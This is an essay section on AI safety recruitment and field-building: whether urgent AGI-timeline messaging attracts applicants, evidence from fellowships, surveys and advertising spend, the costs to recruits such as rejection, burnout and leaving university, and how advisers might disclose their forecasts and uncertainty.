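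The dates would also help with the argument about timelines. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a grantmaker, says that people, including some university students, often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year. It gives this as one reason most recruitment still looks good even if AGI is very close. The claim is based on cases the grantmaker has seen, which are likely to be the memorable ones. A record of everyone admitted would show whether the typical delay was eight months or three years.

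It wouldn't show on its own whether people would have entered the field anyway. To find that out, the programme would also have to follow people it nearly admitted, such as the 63 on the MATS waiting list for summer 2026. A comparison between 120 fellows and 63 near misses would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so it could detect only a large effect. Some of the near misses would also join another fellowship or get into MATS the next time, so the comparison would measure the advantage of getting into MATS that summer, not the effect of fellowships in general.

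People can also stay employed in the field without contributing much to it. A commenter on the grantmaker's post, who expected AI to outdo top human experts by about 2028, guessed that perhaps half the people who start seriously studying or working on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind AI systems in research ability. Others replied that people can contribute in different ways, such as policy and communications. Job titles can't settle this disagreement, so the study would need an independent reviewer to judge a sample of the work.

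A five-year study begun now could still finish before 2030, when some people expect AGI, if the programmes followed people who have already taken part. The people on BlueDot's 2022 course will reach the five-year point in 2027, and so will the fellows from MATS's first open round. BlueDot already has a record of what its 342 participants planned at the start and what 123 of them were doing two years later, so it could look them all up again in a few weeks.

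## Did the urgent message bring people in?

A record of everyone a programme admitted would show who stayed, but not what persuaded them to apply. To find out whether an urgent message recruits people, an organisation would have to randomly assign similar people to see different versions of its pitch, then count how many in each group apply, get in and find jobs.

A test would need at least four versions of the message, because recruiters usually mention a near date and the danger together. One version would mention both, one only the date, one only the danger, and one neither. If an organisation compared just "AGI by 2030 could end in disaster" with "explore a career in AI policy", and the first attracted more applicants, nobody would know whether the date or the danger had attracted them.

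The test would also have to be large. Suppose 2% of people who see the plain version apply, and an urgent version raises this to 2.5%. An organisation would need about 14,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one applicant in 20 later gets a job in the field, it would need about 280,000 people per version to have the same chance of detecting a 25% rise in jobs. 80,000 Hours had 562,535 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2024, which is just enough for that comparison, but those people had already heard its arguments. The results would also take time. The head of marketing at 80,000 Hours wrote in *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience* (2023) that people who change their career plans do so about two years, on average, after first hearing of the organisation.

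No test like this appears to have been published by 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact, MATS or any student group. 80,000 Hours has run smaller experiments. In 2022 it adjusted its website using A/B tests, which randomly show visitors one of two versions, and surveyed people about its messages. In late 2025 it A/B-tested covers for its book. But it doesn't seem to have published anything about whether urgent messages work better than others.

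Some organisations may know more than they have made public. Rethink Priorities runs surveys and experiments for effective altruism groups. In a funding request on Manifund, *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, it said that it had run many message tests for such groups and that 80,000 Hours was a client, but that more than 80% of its projects were private. David Moss, who manages the team, explained that an organisation will pay to test its own advertisement, but none pays for a broader test because the benefit would be small for each and spread across many.

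Student groups seem to have even less evidence. When a reader of *Branding AI Safety Groups* asked for data to support its advice, the author replied that groups didn't have a good record of collecting any, and hoped some would try A/B tests. The author also reported a big jump in applications to groups that had switched from effective altruism branding to AI safety branding. This may well be a real effect, but it comes from changing the label rather than from warning of short timelines or catastrophe. The groups also chose when to switch, and a group that rebrands may have energetic new organisers who would raise applications anyway.

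A recruiter could run the missing test of the urgent message by borrowing the design of a trial registered by Cullen et al. (2026), *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*. The trial randomly gives people different information about AI's effects on jobs, then asks which fields they would like to study or train in. The recruiter would also have to check what people went on to do.

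### Tests of liking and concern

Rethink Priorities has published one of the closest things to a test of catastrophe framing. It showed about 1,400 American adults short descriptions of several causes, randomly assigning each person a moderate or a more controversial version for each cause. For work on AI risk, the moderate version was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, while the more controversial one was about preventing threats that could lead to human extinction. People then rated how much they would like a movement that put resources into the cause.

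They generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the gap varied widely by topic. For pandemics there was no real gap, even though the controversial description mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. So mentioning catastrophe doesn't always put people off.

People's reactions to messages are also hard to predict. Rethink Priorities set up prediction markets on six comparisons from two related experiments, and the markets got only two right. For example, traders expected British adults to prefer "effective giving" to AI safety, but they preferred AI safety. In *Framing EA*, Moss (2025) reported that taglines containing "doing good better", a phrase closely associated with effective altruism, did worse than the alternatives, and a second experiment gave the same result. Recruiters who rely on instinct could easily misjudge how people respond to urgent messages too.

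A smaller experiment, described in Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, measured concern. Wilson randomly gave 100 Americans one of four short texts arguing that catastrophic risks from AI are real. They spent about three minutes on the survey, and 79% said the text had made them more concerned. A story about people gradually losing control of AI had the largest effect, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives. Nobody read a text on another subject for comparison, and asking people whether a text has changed their minds tends to encourage them to say yes.

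Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages for mobilising the public on 1,063 people. They found that messages about extinction did badly and that those about jobs and children had the most potential. They argue that catastrophe framing would be weakened because people avoid reminders of death, and that urgency framing would be weakened because people underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027* feels unrealistic.

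But a recruiter only needs to persuade the few people who might apply, not the average person. In an invented example, a gentle message and a frightening one each reach 100,000 people. 60,000 people like the gentle message and 20 apply, while 20,000 like the frightening one and 50 apply. A fellowship might do better with the frightening message, even though a poll would favour the gentle one. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of mortal danger moved people already in AI safety to act. They conclude that such people are unusual, but those may be the people a small field recruits.

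### What machine-learning researchers liked

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) studied people much more like those technical programmes want to recruit. They randomly selected researchers with papers at three leading machine-learning conferences, and about 28 took part. Everyone read or watched the same eight items in the same order, and rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the overall ranking, in which some items nearly tied.

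| Place | Author and material | Position in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More is Different for AI" | Second |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | Sixth |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | First, with Russell |
| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | Seventh |
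| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | First, with Bowman |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | Fifth |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Fourth |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | Third |

Carlsmith's talk came last. His work on the same subject informed much of 80,000 Hours' current article on power-seeking AI. Participants commonly complained that the materials were too philosophical or speculative, or focused too much on existential risk and fear. They wanted evidence and wanted to hear from AI researchers.

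However, Gates's talk came second, and it was entirely about alignment and existential risk. It described what about 100 AI researchers had said about these arguments in interviews, so the audience may have liked the subject more because the talk included data about their own colleagues. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't paid them yet, though Gates thought they seemed happy to criticise.

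Several people in the LessWrong discussion of the study pointed out a more basic problem. Participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each item, but not whether it changed their minds. Steinhardt's winning posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment, which makes them easier to agree with. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as before, whereas somebody who watched Gates's talk would at least learn that alignment was a real field.

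Gates and Burns also gave participants three pages of forecasts about timelines and risk. These were probably the closest thing in the set to an urgent message, but Gates and Burns didn't collect ratings for them.

### What the advertising bought

80,000 Hours has the most experience paying to reach people. It spent about $120,000 on marketing in 2021 and $2.65 million in 2022. The 2022 total included $1.04 million on free books, $910,000 on sponsoring YouTube channels and other media, and $338,000 on digital advertisements. New newsletter subscribers rose from 30,000 to 167,000.

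However, the list grew by only about 108,000 people during 2022. If both figures are right, about 59,000 people unsubscribed or were removed by 80,000 Hours. By almost every measure the organisation used, the people it reached through marketing were also less inclined to follow its advice than people who had found it in other ways. Its head of marketing had expected this and still thought the work was worthwhile, because a good proportion of the newcomers seemed interested.

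In an earlier experiment, few people are known to have gone from seeing an advertisement to taking the kind of job 80,000 Hours wants for them. The organisation ran a small set of social media advertisements in 2017. Eighteen months later, 70 people who had discovered it through the advertisements said their career plans had changed, and it knew of at least one who had switched to a career it was especially excited about.

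From 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, and it says the results generally met or exceeded its expectations. In the second quarter of 2025, it analysed the impact and concluded that the advertisements weren't attracting particularly promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million and put more effort into its own content, especially video.

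This is useful evidence about advertising, but we can learn little from it about the effect of an urgent message. 80,000 Hours did most of the spending before it started leading with AGI in 2025. The campaign may have failed to find enough suitable people with a general offer of career advice, and a more urgent message might have done better or worse. 80,000 Hours also doesn't appear to have published the analysis, so outsiders can't see how much it spent per promising user or which advertisements attracted those users.

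Reach is a poor measure of how many people enter the field because clicking on an advertisement or subscribing takes almost no effort. Even applications can be cheap to attract. In 2024, an organiser reported spending about $1,260 on social media advertisements for a fellowship and getting 53 to 57 extra applicants, or roughly $23 each (gergo, in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of ~1260 USD worth of social media ads*). If a programme admitted 5% of such applicants, it would pay about $460 for each person admitted. But if the number of places is fixed, each person admitted through an advertisement takes a place from someone else, so the programme gains only the difference between the two.

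80,000 Hours' figures for late 2025 suggest that its reach depended heavily on its budget. It spent less on attracting newsletter subscribers in the second half of the year, and gives this as the main reason that the list grew more slowly and website visits fell. It made AGI by 2030 central to its message that same year, but this evidently didn't make up for the lower spending, at least on those two measures, though its videos were reaching millions of people elsewhere.

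### What people in the field credit

People's own accounts are some evidence of what brought them in. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports which influences people named among their top four in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey. They answered in their own words, so their answers could include a partner or their own curiosity.

| Influence | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
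| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% |
| MATS | 2% |
| The online AI Safety Fundamentals course | 2% |

Most of these are channels, so they don't show whether the urgent message brought people in. Somebody might name a university group because it convinced them that AGI was close, or because they made friends there. The low figures for MATS and the course don't mean much either, since both were only about two years old.

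The writers are a little more informative. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord are all known for warning about catastrophe, and the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice* don't depend on AGI being a few years away. The survey therefore gives more support to the idea that warnings of catastrophe bring people in than to the idea that a near deadline does. But it was done two years before 80,000 Hours began leading with a date, so it can't show how well that worked.

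The grantmaker who wrote the post also collected eight career stories, three of which mention timelines. Max had believed since high school that human-level AI would come in his lifetime, but he didn't know anyone was working on making it go well. He got involved at college through people he met and then a retreat, where someone offered him a job teaching at a machine-learning bootcamp. Kidd read LessWrong in high school but didn't expect AGI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism around 2020.

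Adam's story comes closest to showing that urgency drew someone in. He had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening, but assumed it wouldn't arrive in his lifetime. He joined a reading group at Harvard, where he admired the other members and found most of his close friends. As language models improved, the problem seemed increasingly urgent to him. He then met a researcher at a retreat, applied to MATS and took time off university to work at Redwood Research. The reading group, the friends, the language models and the retreat all seem to have mattered, and he might not have gone to Redwood if any one had been missing.

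The grantmaker chose these people because they were doing high-impact work, and an AI model, Claude, summarised their accounts. Nobody collected accounts from people who heard the same arguments and chose other careers. Still, the accounts repeatedly mention personal contact. The grantmaker speculates that people who have been reading about the subject in a detached way often start to take a career change seriously when they meet others in person. If so, an urgent article might first interest someone who later changes career after talking to a friend, and that person could give the friend most of the credit when a survey asks about the most important influences.

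Student groups' own counts are much smaller. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that about 50 people took part in the programmes of a University of British Columbia group in its first academic year. The organisers believed that within two years at least four people were working on AI safety because of the group. If they were right, that would be a good result for a student club, but it doesn't show which part of the group's message persuaded those four.

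### Other reasons for the growth

Applications have risen while the warnings have become more urgent, but several other things changed over the same years. Most obviously, AI improved and was constantly in the news. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people could see what AI could do without hearing from a recruiter.

Even this explanation doesn't fit all the figures. Applications for 80,000 Hours' advising calls grew by 141% in 2021 and 158% in 2022, then by 40% in 2023 and 19% in 2024. The fastest growth came almost entirely before ChatGPT, and all of it came before 80,000 Hours made short timelines central to its message. The organisation redesigned parts of its website in late 2021 to attract more applications, and its marketing budget rose about 22-fold in 2022. But applications had already more than doubled in 2021, when it spent little on marketing, so advertising can't fully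 explain the growth either.

Money and jobs could have attracted people who were already worried. *Building the field of AI safety* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. The capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, which funds many of the programmes, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Someone who had accepted the argument for years might sensibly have waited for a salary, or a fellowship that paid the rent. A shortage of good software jobs would have a similar effect by making AI safety look better in comparison.

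AI tools may also have made it easier to apply. If an application that once took six hours now takes two, a person can apply to three programmes in the time one used to take. If everyone did so, applications would triple with the same number of people applying. The increase in weaker candidates from 80,000 Hours' job board is consistent with this, but wider publicity could also have caused it.

These explanations can all be true at once, and they may not have separate effects. Someone might apply only because a new chatbot startled them, they heard in a video that little time was left, and a fellowship offered to pay them. If they wouldn't have applied if any one of these had been missing, then all three caused the application, and the credit can't be divided among them.

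Trends in MATS applications can be a misleading measure of the urgent message's appeal. Completed applications fell by 26% between cohort 6.0, in summer 2024, and cohort 7.0 the following winter. There is no sign that warnings about AI became less urgent in those months, and Cotra was finding that some progress had been much faster than she expected. Applications more likely fell because students are freer in summer than because urgency drove people away. They then rose by 66% for the next summer's cohort and fell by 11% for the winter after that.

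Comparing the same season in different years removes the seasonal problem but not the others. Applications rose between the summers of 2024 and 2025, and by 48% between the two winters. Over both periods, AI became more capable, forecast timelines to AGI got shorter and chatbots got better at filling in forms, so any of these changes could explain the rise.

A before-and-after comparison at 80,000 Hours would also make it hard to isolate the effect of an urgent message, because in 2025 the organization narrowed its focus to AGI, launched a video channel and cut its paid advertising within a few months. If it had sent half its subscribers an urgent email and the other half a plainer one on the same day, both groups would have seen the same news and vacancies, so those could not have explained a difference in their responses.

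## What does urgent recruitment cost the people it reaches?

Urgent messages may draw people into AI safety and still leave some of them worse off. Employers may reject them, the work may suit them badly or wear them out, and they may have given up a degree or spent their savings to try it. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and small surveys. Without a test comparing urgent messages with plain ones, it's hard to separate the harm caused by urgency from the harm of any career change that goes wrong.

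### Rejection

A person who hears that the field urgently needs people, and then can't get in, may conclude that the recruiter exaggerated. They may also conclude that they aren't good enough to help with what they now believe is the most important problem in the world, which probably hurts more than an ordinary job rejection.

In a recent series of interviews, eighteen experienced professionals described trying to move into AI safety. Most had spent hundreds of hours on things like applications, courses and conferences. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. One went through eight stages in eight months, including eight hours of work tests, for a job managing a small team. Seven had come to feel they couldn't keep trying.

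One employer in the same series had received 670 applications for a single post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to go forward. Yet some posts stay open for months, because some organisations would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. So AI safety can be short of people and still have no job for a particular able applicant.

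These interviews probably make the problem look worse than it is. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, which would attract people with complaints. The interviewers also didn't separate those who had got in from those who were still trying.

Recruiters can fairly reply that a bad hire wastes other people's time, and that a rejection needn't be final. Returning applicants to MATS do better than first-time applicants. Todd also tells people to apply before they resign, and someone who follows that advice gives up some evenings but keeps their salary. But seven interviewees complained that rejected candidates learn little about why they were rejected. At least one organisation gives them general feedback based on the stage they reached, which takes little work even with 670 applicants.

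People who get into a fellowship still face uncertainty. MATS followed up with 18 people five months after an extension and found that three (17%) were unemployed. It said this was partly because there were fewer safety jobs than people who wanted them.

### Demoralisation and poor choices

In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its users how it had affected the good they did through their careers. 1,021 people (50%) thought it had increased their impact, and 26 (1%) thought it had reduced their impact. Those 26 commonly described becoming demoralised or making a career choice that suited them badly.

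The benefits were often modest. Of the 1,021 people, 266 had taken a different job or course and thought there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. The organisation judged 19 of these cases to be the most impressive and another 69 to be moderately impressive. A count of people helped and harmed gives equal weight to someone who found a podcast useful and someone who spent two years in the wrong job.

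The 26 are also likely to be an undercount, given the survey's length and how 80,000 Hours promoted it. 80,000 Hours did ask about its influence "for good and for bad", but expected the survey to take about 20 minutes. It promoted the survey three times in its newsletter, twice on its podcast, on social media and in effective altruism forums. It emailed everyone it had advised, some of the people it had refused to advise, and people who had told it that it had helped them get a job. The heads of its programmes also wrote personally to people they had influenced.

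People who had become demoralised, unsubscribed and left effective altruism would have been much less likely to see the survey, or to spend 20 minutes answering it for the organisation that had let them down. If people it had harmed were only a tenth as likely to answer as people it had helped (an invented ratio), the true balance would be about one person harmed for every four helped, instead of one for every 39.

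A staff member at 80,000 Hours said that pushing talented people into bad early jobs would be "quite serious", since the organisation exists to do the opposite. They thought such harm was far less common than benefit, but accepted that the sample was skewed. That reading seems reasonable, but the survey took place three years before 80,000 Hours made short timelines central to its message, so it can't show whether the new message has done more harm than the old one.

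Recruiters can also make poor choices about their own time. One former organiser regrets much of the time they spent starting an AI safety club at college, because it took time away from building skills. They believe they have since done far more good through direct work, and advise organisers whose timelines are getting shorter to consider switching. Another field-builder knows students who treat running a group as a full-time job and do the bare minimum to stay enrolled. These are individual accounts, and someone whose direct work has gone well will naturally wish they had started it earlier. But an organiser who tells members that little time is left has the same reason to ask how they should spend their own time.

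### Strain

Luisa Rodriguez, who co-hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, interviewed Spencer Greenberg in June 2026 about the psychological toll of this work. Greenberg's team had surveyed people working on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes, with 60 to 110 respondents per question, according to 80,000 Hours. Among respondents, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, 56% guilt and 54% anxiety or worry. About half (52%) said psychological problems had at least moderately hurt their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

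People who are struggling may be more willing to answer a survey about psychological problems, which would make these percentages too high. But a survey of people working in a field misses people who have already left because of burnout. Greenberg also had no comparison group, though a commenter on the results used a chatbot to find figures for early-career academics, another group of ambitious young people in competitive jobs.

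| Problem | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% were severely or very severely lonely |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% | 24% and 26.5% had symptoms of depression, in two studies |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% had considered leaving over mental health at work |

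The studies asked different questions, and the one on loneliness took place during the pandemic, but their results are similar enough to make it doubtful that fear of extinction explains most of the strain. A reply pointed out that academics suffer from poor pay and too few permanent jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded, so similar results might mean that the subject itself is stressful. But jobs in AI safety aren't very secure either. One estimate for 2025 counted the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers at self-described AI safety organisations, which may be several thousand too low. Fellowships expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research places in 2026, most of them for a few months. People who have to apply for a new position twice a year have reason to be anxious whatever they believe about AGI.

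Urgency probably adds some strain. Therapists told Rodriguez that some clients live in a chronic, low-grade state of emergency, constantly checking the news and feeling unable to stop working. A programme manager in the field suspects that burnout is high even among people who don't work the longest hours, because it's hard to justify resting when the work might prevent a catastrophe.

The field-builder who knew the overworked students spent the summer of 2026 at a shared office for AI safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, and saw a fair amount of burnout there. One resident arrived with good contacts, planning to change their life to work in the field, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and in the Bay Area people could spend lunch, evenings and weekends with others who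 worked on AI.

Urgent recruitment may also distance people from old friends and family. A parent can believe the risk is real and still think their child is crazy to leave university. An old friend can respect the work but find the person doing it more intense and harder to talk to. The field-builder doesn't know how common this is, and planned to supervise interviews with people in the field and, where possible, those close to them. They said they would change their mind if the first ten interviews suggested that people's relationships were mostly fine. For now, there is much better evidence on burnout than on relationships with friends and family.

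On the podcast, Rodriguez accepted that 80,000 Hours asks people to think about very distressing things, and said she finds this hard herself. She and Greenberg also said that the work can provide meaning and a community. *EA Survey 2022*, which covered effective altruism as a whole, supports both points. Respondents who were more involved in effective altruism were more likely to say that it had improved their mental health, and also more likely to say that it had harmed it.

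Another commenter argued that the belief that makes people anxious also persuades them to change career and work hard. Better therapy wouldn't remove this difficulty, and a recruiter may not be able to create the motivation without some of the anxiety. But recruiters can avoid implying that every hour off is a failure. Greenberg compared working with that attitude to an athlete trying to win a race by going flat out at every moment and getting injured.

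### University and savings

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared she might not live to graduate. Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, which summarises a *Forbes* report, adds that she now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and doesn't plan to return.

A four-year degree that began in 2023 would end in 2027. Kokotajlo, whose timelines are short, gives only a 27% chance that AI will match top experts by the end of 2028, and even that wouldn't make extinction certain. So dying before graduation would be unlikely even on an unusually alarming forecast. Blair may have been right to leave anyway, since she found relevant work. But journalists have more reason to interview her than a student who left and found no work. It's also unclear whether any recruiter persuaded her, because she had gone to MIT hoping to meet people who cared about AI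 safety.

*Strah od 'superinteligentne' AI tjera studente Harvarda i MIT-a da napuste faks*, an account of the same *Forbes* report in the Croatian newspaper 24sata, describes a second group of students who leave to build AI products while the market is booming. Neither account gives a number for either group. Even if universities published the number of students who left because of AI, the total would include both those who feared a catastrophe and those who wanted to start a company.

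There is just as little evidence on savings. The forum post *No one in my org puts money in their pension* is about one organisation. In another discussion of short timelines, someone said they were still saving for retirement but spending more freely on their quality of life and giving more parties for people they loved, which sounds fairly healthy. Nobody has counted how many people follow either example.

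*How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes estimating the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you plan to retire, and saving that percentage of what you would otherwise have saved. Somebody who puts the chance at 30% would save 30% as much, but if AI doesn't arrive, they will have less than a third of the pension they wanted. The post suggests saving somewhat more than this rule indicates. How much more depends on how badly a person would mind being poor in old age. In a simple economic model where doubling what someone spends cuts the value of their next pound by three-quarters, the right share to save is roughly the square root of the probability, or 55% here.

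Some people in effective altruism already give cautious advice. One commenter on *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* strongly discourages almost anyone from dropping out of college without an excellent alternative. The commenter thinks a degree may become a more valuable signal, because AI will make it harder for employers to tell applicants apart with work tests.

People may not always be able to go back to their previous path, though Todd hopes they can. One person who left a job working with children for effective altruism described years of being unproductive and unhappy. When they tried to return, they couldn't do the old job as well as before. The family support they had planned to fall back on was also no longer available. This is a single case and the account doesn't mention AI, but it shows how a choice can become irreversible even when the person has made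 a sensible plan for reversing it.

### When the date moves

80,000 Hours was right to say that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive after 2030 than before it, because a recruiter who revises a forecast in response to evidence is more trustworthy than one who never does. But someone who left a degree in 2025 because of the earlier date might reasonably feel misled, particularly if they remembered "by 2030" but forgot "plausible".

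The more confidently a recruiter predicts AGI by a certain date, the more trust they should lose if it doesn't arrive. Suppose one recruiter gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 and another gives 90%. If 2030 passes without AGI, the first had given that outcome a 70% chance and the second only 10%, so a listener who had found them equally credible should now favour the first by seven to one. A recruiter who said only that AGI by 2030 was "plausible" would lose very little trust, but wouldn't have earned any if AGI had arrived by then.

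The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, warns that exaggerated claims about AGI could leave people unwilling to listen when it actually arrives. He also thinks melodrama draws attention away from present harms such as cybercrime and misinformation. Marcus has long criticized the short-timelines camp, but his warning should worry people in it most, because they expect to need the public's attention soon.

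The mood has changed quickly. In August 2025, Matteo Wong wrote in *The Atlantic* that the industry's apocalyptic voices were becoming "more panicked" (*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*). Six months later, Wiblin and Rodriguez's *80,000 Hours Podcast* released an episode called "What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?" According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Kokotajlo and others have explained in interviews for *MIT Technology Review* why they are still worried. But a newcomer who understood the predicted date and the risk as a single claim may stop believing both when the date moves.

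People who acted on the old version of a website and have since stopped visiting won't see a new footnote. A later date mostly strengthens the case for training first, so students who are about to cut their training short have the most to gain from hearing about it.

### How forcefully should an adviser speak?

Many people in the field believe that the danger is near. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left the company in September, warning that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, the first MATS mentor, who now helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, agreed that the belief was sincere. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%, though he thinks the risk from present models is low.

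An adviser who believes this and talks to a student only about finding fulfilling work would be hiding the main reason for their advice. 80,000 Hours faced a milder version of this complaint before it changed its strategy. A charity researcher said that its home page didn't mention AGI and that its "Start Here" page took 22 paragraphs to explain that it put existential risks first. The researcher had pledged to give to charity since 2014, but only realised how much the organisation focused on AGI after starting work in effective altruism. Someone who runs a similar service replied that 80,000 Hours ranked AI first on its page of problems, and that readers could benefit from the career guide without knowing its priorities. That may be true of the guide, but someone booking a careers call would want to know what the adviser was likely to recommend.

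Honesty is a good reason to state the danger plainly, but it doesn't justify leaving out the uncertainty. Coxon's sentence and Hubinger's could come from people with the same beliefs, but only Hubinger's includes how likely he thinks the disaster is.

The case for restraint is that advisers have a lot of influence over people who can't easily check what they say. Many people enter AI safety before they know what they are good at or how hard they can work. The person urging them to hurry may also choose who gets a place, write references and need good recruitment figures for the next grant. One professional in the interviews held back criticism of an organisation because it acted as their reference. A 19-year-old has even less power to argue, and will suffer most of the harm if the advice is wrong.

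In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter headed "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". He addressed it to researchers he had trained and others who had trained on his work. He confessed that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm, which he called motivated reasoning. His confession strengthens his appeal, but it also shows that a sincere expert can underestimate the risk for years when a career depends on the answer. An adviser who makes a living by recruiting people could overestimate it for the same reason. Bengio is also writing to people who can judge his technical claims and have skills that other employers want. A first-year student who received the letter would find it much harder to judge whether he was right.

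An adviser may therefore speak forcefully about the danger, provided that they give their evidence and uncertainty. They can say "I think this could kill us, and I'd put the chance at 10%" if that is what they believe. They have much less right to be as forceful about what a particular person should do, such as leave a degree, because that depends on the person's skills, savings and chances of finding work, which the adviser may barely know.

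Cautious recruitment will probably lose the field a few people it needs, which is an objection to it if the danger really is near. But a recruit who would have stayed away after hearing the odds is also more likely to regret joining, and others in the field then have to work with that person.

To disclose fairly, an adviser would first give their probability of AGI by a stated year and the date they last revised it. They would also give a forecast from a well-informed person who disagrees, with that person's reasons, since a bare number from an unnamed sceptic is easy to ignore. The adviser should separately give their estimate of the risk and say who pays them.

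The adviser should also tell the newcomer the odds of getting in before the newcomer spends months applying. At a programme that admits 5% of applicants, the typical applicant should expect to be rejected. Someone who made ten such applications would have about a 60% chance of ten rejections if the decisions were independent. They aren't, because a weakness that leads to one rejection will often lead to others. Many applicants therefore face worse odds than that, while a few strong ones face much better odds.

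Finally, the adviser should help the person make a fallback plan in case they don't find a place in AI safety, or they find one and AGI turns out to be decades away. Someone with a job should decide how many months of savings they can spend and ask whether their employer would take them back. A student should find out before leaving how long the university would hold their place.
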